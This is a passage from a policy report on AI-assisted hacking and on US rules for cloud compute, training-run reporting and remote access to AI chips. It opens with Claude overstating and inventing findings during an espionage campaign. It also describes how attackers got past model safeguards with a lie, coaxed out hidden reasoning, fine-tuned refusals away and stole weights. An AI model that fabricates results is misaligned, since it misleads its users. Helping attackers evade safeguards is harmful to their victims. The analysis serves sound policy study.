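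Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or "critical" discoveries that turned out to be public information. The hackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check Anthropic's account, and some researchers urged caution for that reason, according to the certification company AI CERTs. Anthropic named no victims and published no server addresses or other technical traces that would help other investigators look for the same group. It based the 80 to 90% figure on the pace and volume of requests but did not show the calculation. It also had a commercial interest, since it advised security teams to use AI for defence and sells a model for that purpose. But the account is not especially flattering to Anthropic, because the hackers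 got past its safeguards with a simple lie.

Even if the true share of automated work was much lower, the hackers needed accounts with an AI company and some servers for their tools, but did not need to train a model.

### Hosted models since 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a wider range of attackers using similar methods between December 2025 and August 2026. This time the company published addresses and domains for several cases.

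A Russian-speaking group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers the group's activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign. When security software detected the group's malicious programs, its AI agents rebuilt them until they went undetected. The SVR ran the SolarWinds campaign without AI agents like these, so here AI made an already capable intelligence service faster.

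Other attackers had far fewer resources. A group in Changsha, China, which included two undergraduates, ran agents around the clock to search for flaws in the software of security products and network equipment. One of these searches found more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in a month. A French-speaking activist working alone broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, many of them connected with European politics. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen access keys.

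None of the attackers in these cyber cases used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits the safeguards on those models, though it can only count the misuse it detects. The attackers still did considerable damage with models below the frontier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they organise AI agents rather than by technical skill.

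An attacker who uses a hosted model needs to keep an account. Anthropic banned the groups it found, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity. But a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days had already used automation to get past identity checks on other services. It also set up fake verification pages, where victims completed genuine checks and the group took over the verified sessions. The group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

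These reports probably make hosted models look more important than they are, because an AI company can study what its own users do but has no record of attackers who run open-weight models on their own servers.

### Open weights and fine-tuning

People who use open-weight models have no provider who can ban them or read their requests. The model may still refuse to help with an attack, but fine-tuning can make it refuse much less often. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM.

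The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks in 2025, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model six months behind could complete tasks about 40% as long as the best models can, and a model ten months behind could complete tasks about 23% as long. This gap matters to an attacker facing a well-defended network, but much less to one whose victims are slow to patch their software.

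The lag also roughly indicates how long any advantage lasts. If the 2025 lag held, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and February 2027, six to ten months after Anthropic gave its partners access. It could appear sooner, since the gap has narrowed, or later if open-weight developers struggle to match the latest advances.

Attackers can also fine-tune an open-weight model. Companies do this routinely. Cognition, an American firm, makes programming models by further training open-source ones, according to the research firm Sacra. Criminals have tried it too. In 2023 the seller of WormGPT said he had trained GPT-J, a small open model, on data about malicious software. A threshold meant for large training runs would not catch fine-tuning on this scale, and one low enough to catch it would also cover a vast number of students and small businesses.

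### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). None of the three had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

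By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic attributed these campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence":

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

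At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. The companies usually connected through proxy services, which use stolen access keys and open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another.

The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before an answer. A model trained on these steps can learn how to approach a problem as well as its answer. Anthropic normally hides or summarises the steps, so the companies used tricks to make Claude write them out. One company tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

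Zhipu targeted hacking skills directly. Its researchers used public data on vulnerabilities to create "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to break into a system. They then collected solutions from another American developer's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them. They had first tried Fable, but its cyber safeguards made the answers less useful, so they switched to models with weaker safeguards.

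Distillation can pass on hacking ability even when the questions have little to do with hacking. Anthropic found in its research that general reasoning learned this way carries over to other fields, including cyber, but the original model's safeguards don't transfer to the new model. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has not published the underlying account data, so its descriptions of how much they gained deserve some caution. It is particularly hard for outsiders to tell how much Claude's answers improved Qwen or GLM.

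A limit on training compute only partly restricts distillation. A company that distills another's model still needs a reasonably good model of its own to train on the answers, which takes a lot of compute to make. But a distillation campaign of Alibaba's size takes an estimated 7 × 10²² operations, only about 2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights of a leading model avoids the cost of training one. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of V3 takes up about 700 gigabytes, which would fit on one portable drive. The thief could run the stolen model on the same hardware as an open-weight model and fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

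In the best-known case so far, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had leaked them on a public file-sharing network. The criminals who tried to reach the unreleased Claude model wanted to use it, not to copy its weights. But SemiAnalysis's tests of AI clouds suggest that weights could be stolen, at least where a developer keeps them on badly isolated machines. Better security at AI companies and their cloud providers would reduce this risk. Limits on training compute would not reduce it, and if they worked well, they would make stolen weights more valuable.

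### Training compute as a measure of capability

More training compute generally produces a more capable model. It lets a developer use more parameters and data, which reduces the model's errors in predicting text fairly predictably. Compute is also convenient for regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But regulators want to know what a model can do, and several developments have made training compute a less reliable indicator of that.

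One problem with a fixed compute threshold is that better data and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. If that amount halves every eight months, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at first would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, and could fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would solve this problem, but it would bring in more and more ordinary developers. Cheaper chips add to the difficulty because they put any given number of operations within reach of more people.

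In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights so that successful attempts become more likely. Hacking suits this method well because a program can check automatically whether an attempt worked. A developer can therefore add a lot of specialised skill to a model without repeating the initial training. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which separate groups of machines can do without very fast links between them. A definition based on one tightly connected cluster could therefore miss part of the work.

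An attacker can also compensate for a weaker model by running it more often or for longer. GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company in 3 of 10 attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Repeated attempts are most useful for finding flaws in a copy of a program, where a failure wastes only computing time. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

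A model trained with more compute is also not necessarily more useful to an attacker. A very large model for generating video may be useless for hacking, and a large language model with good safeguards may be less useful than a smaller one without any. A high compute threshold is still a reasonable way to identify the few training runs most likely to produce a new leading model, but a poor way to identify all the models that could help an attacker.

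### Attacks that use AI chips without training

AI chips can also help attackers directly. In September 2026, engineers used them to set two records for breaking RSA encryption, without training a model for the purpose. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who works out the primes can read messages meant for the key's owner or forge the owner's signature.

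The previous record, set in 2020, was the factoring of an 829-bit number called RSA-250. It took tens of thousands of machines and about 2,700 core-years (the work of 2,700 processor cores for a year), according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition announced that he had factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, told Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that he would expect RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. Lu estimated that his work took the equivalent of about 13.5 years on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for AI, or $400,000 at market prices. On these rough figures, one GPU did the work of about 600 ordinary cores.

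Hall's early article suggested that Lu had not used AI, but noted conflicting statements from Cognition. kjfriedo's later report on the Czech site Root.cz, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits GPUs and AI agents with helping to factor RSA-260.

Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used an existing method to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896 and published the factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is an average of roughly 1,100 chips at a time. The job would have cost about $900,000 at Lu's prices, but Weis used spare time on up to 2,048 chips, according to a Japanese summary of his post, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026).

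Most current RSA keys are safe from this kind of attack. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. But Weis considers old 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre GPUs. In November, Google DeepMind's agents found two ways to make attacks on such keys cheaper (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). An attacker who broke the key that an old device uses to check its updates could send it malicious software that looked genuine.

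Few criminals would spend a million dollars factoring a key when a stolen password costs almost nothing, though an intelligence service might if the key were valuable enough. A duty to report training runs would not reveal this work, because factoring is not training. A rule on who may use the chips would cover it, but much of the factoring can be split among unconnected machines, so a customer could spread that part over several providers.

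### The argument for limiting training anyway

The best argument for limits concerns states, so supporters can concede that most hackers will never train a large model. A state that uses a hosted American model depends on a foreign company that can watch what it does, refuse to help and close its accounts. Anthropic interrupted the 2025 espionage campaign this way. A state with its own leading model would not depend on such a company, and could train the model to help with attacks from the start.

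Secrecy is another reason for states to want their own models. The American company Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic therefore saw surveillance footage from a user it believes has links to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database. An intelligence service could hardly accept the risk of such exposure for its most sensitive operations.

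A state or company that trains a model can also share it with allies or criminals, or publish it, which is practically irreversible. Someone had to train every open-weight model that attackers download, so limits that slowed Chinese developers could also slow the supply of models for campaigns like the one against PaperCut users. This is the most convincing link between training compute and ordinary cyber-attacks, although it does not depend on attackers renting a cluster.

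Restricting access to training compute has a smaller benefit than it first appears, because states can already run open-weight models in private. Training a new model gains them only the difference in capability between the best open model and the frontier, and distillation narrows that difference further for a fraction of the compute. Limits on Chinese developers would also do nothing about open-weight models from other countries, and would deprive defenders of some useful free models.

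Still, a delay of a few months can matter when hacking ability doubles in less than five months. A state that had the first model able to find a certain kind of flaw could collect zero-day vulnerabilities before anyone else knew to look for them. Limits on training would help more if defenders used the delay to fix their software, as Project Glasswing's partners tried to do.

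## The proposed duty to identify foreign customers and report training runs

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a large model. The proposal came before the United States tried to stop some foreign companies from renting AI chips. It has never taken effect, but it sets out in detail what providers would have to do about the danger of attackers training their own models.

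### How AI training joined the cyber emergency

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 treated American developers and foreign cloud customers separately. Section 4.2(a) used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence, to make companies report on the large models they were developing, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The provisions on foreign customers, sections 4.2(c) and (d), relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. In the order (Federal Register, 2023), the president finds that "additional steps must be taken" to deal with the cyber emergency declared in 2015. The order also takes its definitions of cloud services from the 2021 order on identity checks.

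This legal route may explain some of the wording. IEEPA requires an emergency, and one already existed for foreign cyber-attacks, so it was convenient to describe the models as tools attackers could use. A government worried about foreign AI development for different reasons would have had the same incentive to describe them that way.

Section 4.2(c) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose that providers report foreign customers' large training runs. Providers would also have to stop supplying any foreign reseller that did not report such runs by its own customers. Section 4.2(d) gave the Secretary 180 days to propose that foreign resellers verify their customers' identities. The department put these proposals in one document with the identity checks that President Trump had ordered in 2021, which were by then two and a half years overdue. The document would therefore carry out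 two separate orders, as SIIA (2024), a trade association for the information industry, noted in its comment, and only one of them mentions AI.

### The interim test of 10²⁶ operations

The order left the Secretary to decide which models counted. Until then, a model counted if it required more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained in a single data centre on a fast-linked cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second.

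Both conditions had to hold, which made the test narrower than the one for American developers. Those developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever machines they used, and any model above 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large clusters had to report their clusters separately. If a foreign customer had split a run of 10²⁶ operations between two data centres, the run would have met the first condition but not the second, so the provider would not have had to report it.

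A long run on a slightly smaller cluster could also have escaped the reporting duty. Suppose a foreign customer rented 50,000 H100s in one data centre. Their combined peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, half the threshold. At 40% of that peak, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 5 × 10¹⁹) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days. But the H100 is roughly twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which brings the same cluster just about to the threshold of 10²⁰. The order does not specify which format to count, so the provider's duty to report could have depended on which one it used.

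### Which firms and services the proposal covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a provider as any US person that offers IaaS, including American resellers. A US company's foreign branches would count because they are legally part of the company, but not its foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies. Commenters had argued that including subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 order. Excluding them may leave a gap, because an American cloud company could sign up foreign customers through a subsidiary abroad. However, a subsidiary that held an account with its parent might count as a foreign reseller and have to make the checks anyway.

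The bureau said its definition of IaaS would include content delivery networks like Funnull's, proxy services, and services that translate domain names into IP addresses, but not domain name registration. This reading is hard to reconcile with the definition itself, which requires that customers be able to run software of their choosing, because users of a proxy service normally cannot do that.

### The Customer Identification Program

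Each provider would need a written Customer Identification Program (CIP) suited to its size, services and risks. The provider would first have to establish whether a new customer was a US person, using "reasonable due diligence" to check anyone who claimed to be one. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply. The first step would still affect Americans, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information.

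The provider would collect from foreign customers the details listed in the 2021 order, such as names, payment details and IP addresses. The bureau dropped one item on the list, national identification numbers, as unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The provider would also ask where the customer intended to use the service. It would then check the information, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was.

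Many customers are companies, and it is hard to tell from a company's name who controls it. The proposal therefore extended the checks to beneficial owners, meaning any individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. The 25% threshold is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. If a company has five equal shareholders, each owns only 20%, so the provider would have to rely on the vaguer test of control. The provider would also have to rely on that test for a company owned by a foreign state, which may have no individual owners. The bureau asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

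The CIP would also have to include procedures for failed checks. The provider might refuse the account, allow limited use under closer monitoring while it kept trying to verify the customer, or close an account already open. It would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. Investigators could then consult them after the rented server was gone, which would help in cases like SolarWinds, where analysts were still finding servers four months after the campaign became public.

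Every year, providers would certify to the department that they had reviewed and updated the program. They would also report how many customers they had, which foreign resellers they used and how many foreign accounts remained unverified. The bureau expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule.

### Foreign resellers and the 30-day cut-off

The United States cannot easily enforce its law against a reseller in another country, so the proposal would regulate foreign resellers through the American providers that supply them. Each foreign reseller would need its own CIP, and its provider would have to give the department a copy within ten days of a request. A provider would have to act if it had evidence that a reseller lacked a proper program or was not making a good-faith effort to prevent attacks. If the provider knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would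 have to end the relationship within 30 days.

This gives resellers a strong reason to cooperate, since losing their supplier could put them out of business. But it also makes the provider responsible for inspecting its own customers. The provider earns money from each reseller and sees only what the reseller chooses to show it, at least until an attack comes to light. If resellers sell to other resellers, there may be several contracts between the provider and the person using the server.

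### An exemption for providers that look for abuse

A provider could get an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it was good at preventing abuse. It would need a program to identify and respond to warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The department would also consider whether the provider helped law enforcement and joined an industry group for sharing data about attackers.

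The exemption partly answers the objection that mules and stolen accounts defeat checks at sign-up. Silent Push traced Funnull's addresses through their behaviour without needing to know who had rented them, and a provider with an exemption would look for similar patterns. Some commenters on the department's earlier plans opposed any exemptions, arguing that they would defeat the purpose of the 2021 order. That seems too strict, because a provider that finds attackers by watching their behaviour serves the order's purpose better than one that collects copies of passports. The exemption would not cover reports on training runs.

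### One training run, from order to report

Suppose a foreign developer signs a contract on 1 March to train a model on an American provider's cluster, and its plans meet the technical test. The provider should already know who the developer is from the identity check. The contract is a "covered transaction" under the proposal because it "results or could result in" the training of a large model of the relevant kind. The provider must report it within 15 calendar days, by 16 March, even if training has not begun.

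If the developer rents through a foreign reseller, the reseller has until 16 March to tell the provider, and the provider has until 31 March to tell the department. A cluster at the order's threshold, running at 40% of its peak, completes 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If training began on the day of signing, it could therefore finish on 30 March, before the government knew about it.

The report would identify the customer in much the same detail as the CIP, including payment details and IP addresses. It would then give:

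- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and finish dates
- training practices, including the model of AI chip
- how the weights would be stored and protected
- any security incidents in the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to weights or source code.

The questions about security are sensible, because a stolen model is dangerous whoever trained it. But the list does not include the model's purpose, its training data or how well it can hack. If the department asked for more information, the provider would have another 15 days to answer. It would also have 15 days to correct any mistake it discovered in its report.

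The duty applies only if the provider has "knowledge" of the transaction, a term the Bureau of Industry and Security took from export-control law. It covers both actual knowledge and awareness of a "high probability", which the government can infer if a provider consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider therefore could not protect itself by refusing to read a customer's technical plans. But the proposal does not clearly specify how far a provider must investigate a customer who volunteers nothing. Providers would have to describe the tools they use to detect large training runs, which implies that they should have some. The proposal does not resolve the technical question of whether they can detect such runs without looking into customers' data.

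Three of the bureau's examples go beyond the simple contract. In the first, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. The deal is reportable if the investor has reason to believe that company will use the credits to train a large model of the relevant kind. In the second, a model turns out to be more capable than planned, and the run becomes reportable when the provider has reason to believe this has happened. In the third, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in another company's building. The company doing the training, not the building's owner, has to report it.

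### A definition that fits nearly every capable model

The proposal applies to models that are able to "aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity". It names seven such activities:

- social engineering
- vulnerability discovery
- denial-of-service attacks
- data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that another model learns from
- selecting and prioritising targets
- generating or spreading disinformation or misinformation
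- remote command and control.

The list is not exhaustive, and a model only has to be able to "aid" with some "aspects" of one activity. Any competent language model can write a persuasive email, which would help with social engineering. Most can also write code, sort a list of companies by revenue or draft a false news story. It would be hard to build a useful general-purpose model that could do none of these things. Disinformation does not fit the proposal's own definition of malicious cyber-enabled activity, which concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, because someone can spread a false story without interfering with anyone else's computer.

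Nearly every capable general model meets this part of the definition, so the technical conditions would determine which models count. The department would publish those conditions later, and they might include the amount of computing power used in pre-training, the long initial stage of training. DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen far below the interim reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as would many models that are good enough to help attackers. A much lower threshold would have covered them, but also a great deal of ordinary commercial work.

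The proposal did not set its most important number. The bureau planned to set it later through interpretive rules, which American agencies can generally issue without asking for public comment. This approach had a good reason, since a figure fixed in 2024 would soon have been out of date. But commenters had to judge the burden of reporting without knowing whether it would affect a few customers a year or thousands.

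The proposal defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", which includes fine-tuning. Whether a fine-tuning run must be reported could depend on which computing power is counted. If the total included the computing power used to train the original model, a small foreign company's run might have to be reported even if it only spent an afternoon adapting a very large open-weight model. If only the customer's own run counted, the same company would be far below any plausible threshold. The second reading is more practical, but an attacker who fine-tuned a powerful model for hacking would go unreported.

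### What the government could do about a customer

The training provision requires only a report. A foreign customer would not need permission to train, and the provider would not have to wait for the government to respond. In its letter to Congress about the order, the White House described these provisions as "record-keeping and reporting requirements". A foreign reseller could lose its supply for failing to report its customers' training, but not for the training itself.

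The power to exclude customers came from the special measures in the 2021 order, which depend on malicious use. A company that trained a large model but had no part in any attack would not meet this test, however capable the model. It could still lose access if the Secretary acted against its whole country because of attacks by others.

The proposal is also inconsistent about when a ban would take effect. Its introduction says a decision would take effect 30 days after publication. The draft rule says the Secretary would impose the measure immediately, but gives providers at least 180 days before they must do anything. Each measure would lapse 365 days after the decision unless the Secretary renewed it. If the 180-day provision prevailed, a ban would bind providers for only about half of its first year. An attacker who knew a ban was coming could use the delay to set up a new front company.

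The department had one other route to a ban. After reviewing a provider's compliance, it could examine a transaction under its separate programme for information and communications technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, the Secretary can prohibit or set conditions on transactions under that programme if they pose certain risks. But the programme is meant to protect American supply chains from technology that comes from foreign adversaries, so it is not well suited to foreign customers who rent American machines.

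The penalties mainly threatened providers. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was greater. A provider that failed to report a $50 million training contract could face a penalty of $100 million. For wilful violations, the proposal also allowed criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

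### The government's estimate of costs and benefits

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the whole scheme would cost American companies between about $277,000 and $171.7 million a year. These totals spread one-off costs over ten years at a discount rate of 7%.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,000 | $0.4 million |
| Writing a CIP | $25,000 | $2.3 million |
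| Checking customers | $78,000 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the CIP | $97,000 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certifications | $35,000 | $6.6 million |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,000 | $2.9 million |
| Processing reports from resellers and on training runs | $26,000 | $15.2 million |
| Total | $277,000 | $171.7 million |

The high estimate is more than 600 times the low one, and neither is very convincing. The low one assumes 20 providers each open 100 relevant accounts a year, and that each check takes an operations manager 20 minutes, at a cost of $39. But the bureau says four large companies dominate this market, and a global cloud provider surely gains far more than 100 foreign customers a year. At $39 a check, a provider with a million new foreign accounts would spend $39 million, although it would probably automate most of the work. The high estimate counts too many firms, because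 it includes every American telecommunications reseller.

Both estimates count only the time of managers and lawyers, and leave out new software, the costs to foreign resellers and any business lost to foreign competitors. The bureau estimated that a provider would need 20 minutes on average to report a training run, which seems optimistic for a form that asks about four years of security incidents. It put the government's own cost at $409,200, based on two officials each spending ten hours on each of 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour, but those figures multiply to $1,023,000.

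The bureau did not put a value on the benefits because it said it lacked the data, and it could not say with certainty how many attacks there were. It argued only that attacks are costly and becoming more frequent.

Americans reported losing over $200 million to the scam sites linked to Funnull. Preventing one fraud of that size each year would more than cover the bureau's high estimate of the scheme's annual cost, and preventing two average losses of $150,000 would cover the low estimate. This is not a demanding standard, but Funnull's use of account mules suggests that some of the worst offenders would get past the checks. The comparison also does not support requiring reports on training runs, because the scams did not depend on training a model.

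### The public comments

The first of the department's two consultations, a preliminary notice issued in September 2021 before AI training was part of the plan, drew 21 comments. Many supported broad record-keeping, and commenters generally favoured verifying all prospective customers. Many also wanted police to regain access to information about domain-name owners, which had become harder to get since the European Union's data protection law. The 2024 proposal excluded domain registration, so it would not have restored that access.

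The second round of comments closed on 29 April 2024, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Several organisations objected strongly, including the i2Coalition, which represents companies that run internet infrastructure. It complained that the definition of IaaS was vague enough to cover almost any online service where users type something in. i2Coalition (2024) exaggerates a little, since the text requires that customers can run their own software. But the bureau invited the criticism by including proxy services and content delivery networks. It could have answered most of it by listing only the services it had in mind.

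The same comment found no substantial support in the record for the claim that the rule would work. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, likewise found no clear public evidence that this measure was better than others. This objection is fair, but it is stronger against the training reports than against the identity checks. There is good evidence that attackers rent American servers, although it is unclear whether identity checks would stop them. The government had not shown that the problem behind the training reports existed. Supporters can reply that a reporting duty is an inexpensive way to find out, and that the government might otherwise have no proof until an attack happens. That is a reasonable defence of requiring a short report on a few very large runs, but it does not justify checking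 every foreign customer who rents a small server.

ITIF also feared that foreign customers would lose trust in American clouds because the rule would create at least the appearance of government interference. Some commenters in the 2021 round had also warned that the threat of special measures would drive business to foreign providers. The bureau could point to the legal limits on those measures, including the duty to consider their effect on legitimate business. But a customer in Germany might choose a European provider without learning about those limits.

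In *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, raised valid concerns about collecting and disclosing information on users. A foreign journalist or dissident who rents an American server may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a database of names, payments and log-in addresses would be valuable to the governments they fear. The proposal tried to reduce the risk by limiting which employees could see the records and calling for protections such as encryption. Most of the records would stay with the provider unless investigators obtained them lawfully. These safeguards are useful, but attackers often break into companies that have promised to protect their customers' data.

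### After the AI order

According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by then. Two months later, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still described the proposal as neither enacted nor finalised. There is no sign of a final rule or formal withdrawal since, so the proposal appears dormant as of late 2026.

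The revocation of the AI order removed the instruction behind only part of the draft rule, namely the training reports and the specific duties on foreign resellers. A lawyer might argue that the reports could survive, because the rule's formal list of legal authorities names the 2021 order but not the AI order. That argument would be weak, because the 2021 order is about identity checks and malicious use and does not mention training.

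The identity checks have a stronger legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's website lists the 2021 order among those that direct its work. That order also relies on the cyber emergency declared in 2015. The White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation’s Cybersecurity* amended the emergency order in June 2025 but kept the emergency in place. Neither fact proves that the department intends to finish the rule, which is now more than five years late. But the department could probably revive the checks on foreign customers without a new order, while a duty to report their training runs would need another legal basis.

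A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but the Congressional Research Service describes its national security oversight of models as voluntary. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is compulsory. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres need a licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries that include China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as preventing customers from getting round existing chip restrictions, and does not mention cyber-attacks. Under the 2024 proposal, suppliers would have reported a French company and a Chinese one alike, and both could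 have carried on training. The 2026 rule does not apply to the French company unless its ultimate parent is in one of the listed places, but the Chinese company's supplier must get a licence first.

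## Export controls on remote access to AI chips

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to AI chips in November 2026, it had to work around its own long-standing view that renting out a computer is not an export. Export controls apply when an item leaves the country, or when it gets a new user or a new use abroad, but a rented chip stays where it is. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but a Chinese company could still lawfully use the same chips over the internet in a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia.

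### Why renting was not exporting

BIS explained its view in three advisory opinions, which are letters applying the rules to particular facts. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes them. In 2009 BIS concluded that a provider is not the exporter when a customer uses its computers to create controlled technology and then downloads it. In 2011 it added that the provider therefore needs no export licence for foreign IT staff who can see such data. In 2014 it decided that letting customers use a program online is not an export of the program, as long as they do not download it.

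The 2014 opinion let companies sell online software without treating every customer's log-in as a possible export. But the same reasoning also covered AI chips, because a customer who trains a model on a rented chip receives the results of the computation but not the chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of the gap in November 2023. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if the company itself operated elsewhere. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider outside China. Such a provider now needed a licence to buy chips for a data centre in Ireland, for example, but it could still rent them from an Irish company. In May 2026 suppliers were still asking whether the 2023 requirement applied, and BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement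 of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did, for all destinations outside the United States.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance of 2025

The Biden administration tried to address chip rental by setting conditions on chip purchases. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country. The United States and 18 allies and partners were in the top tier, and Macau and the D:5 countries were in the bottom tier. Every other country had a quota of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's power. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates this to about 50,000 high-end AI chips.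 A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

For some transactions, the company receiving the chips had to certify that it would not transfer them outside the top tier. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this certification also covered giving customers access through IaaS. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 Nvidia H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first chips left. A buyer who broke it would have violated the conditions of the sale, so BIS did not need to decide that rental was an export.

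In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and issued guidance on the use of chips to train AI models. A supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use its chips to train a model for a company based in a D:5 country, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance relied on older controls on dangerous end uses and did not restrict ordinary commercial training. A supplier would rarely know that a customer's general-purpose model was meant for an intelligence service.

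In January 2026 BIS again attached conditions to chip sales, this time for some advanced chips sold to China itself. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Chinese buyer to use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The government thus allowed some Chinese companies to own advanced chips under licence, while others could rent them abroad without a licence.

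### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution: letting BIS require licenses for remote access itself. The House passed a first version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The full House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, with 39 members not voting, according to the bill-tracking site The Lobby.

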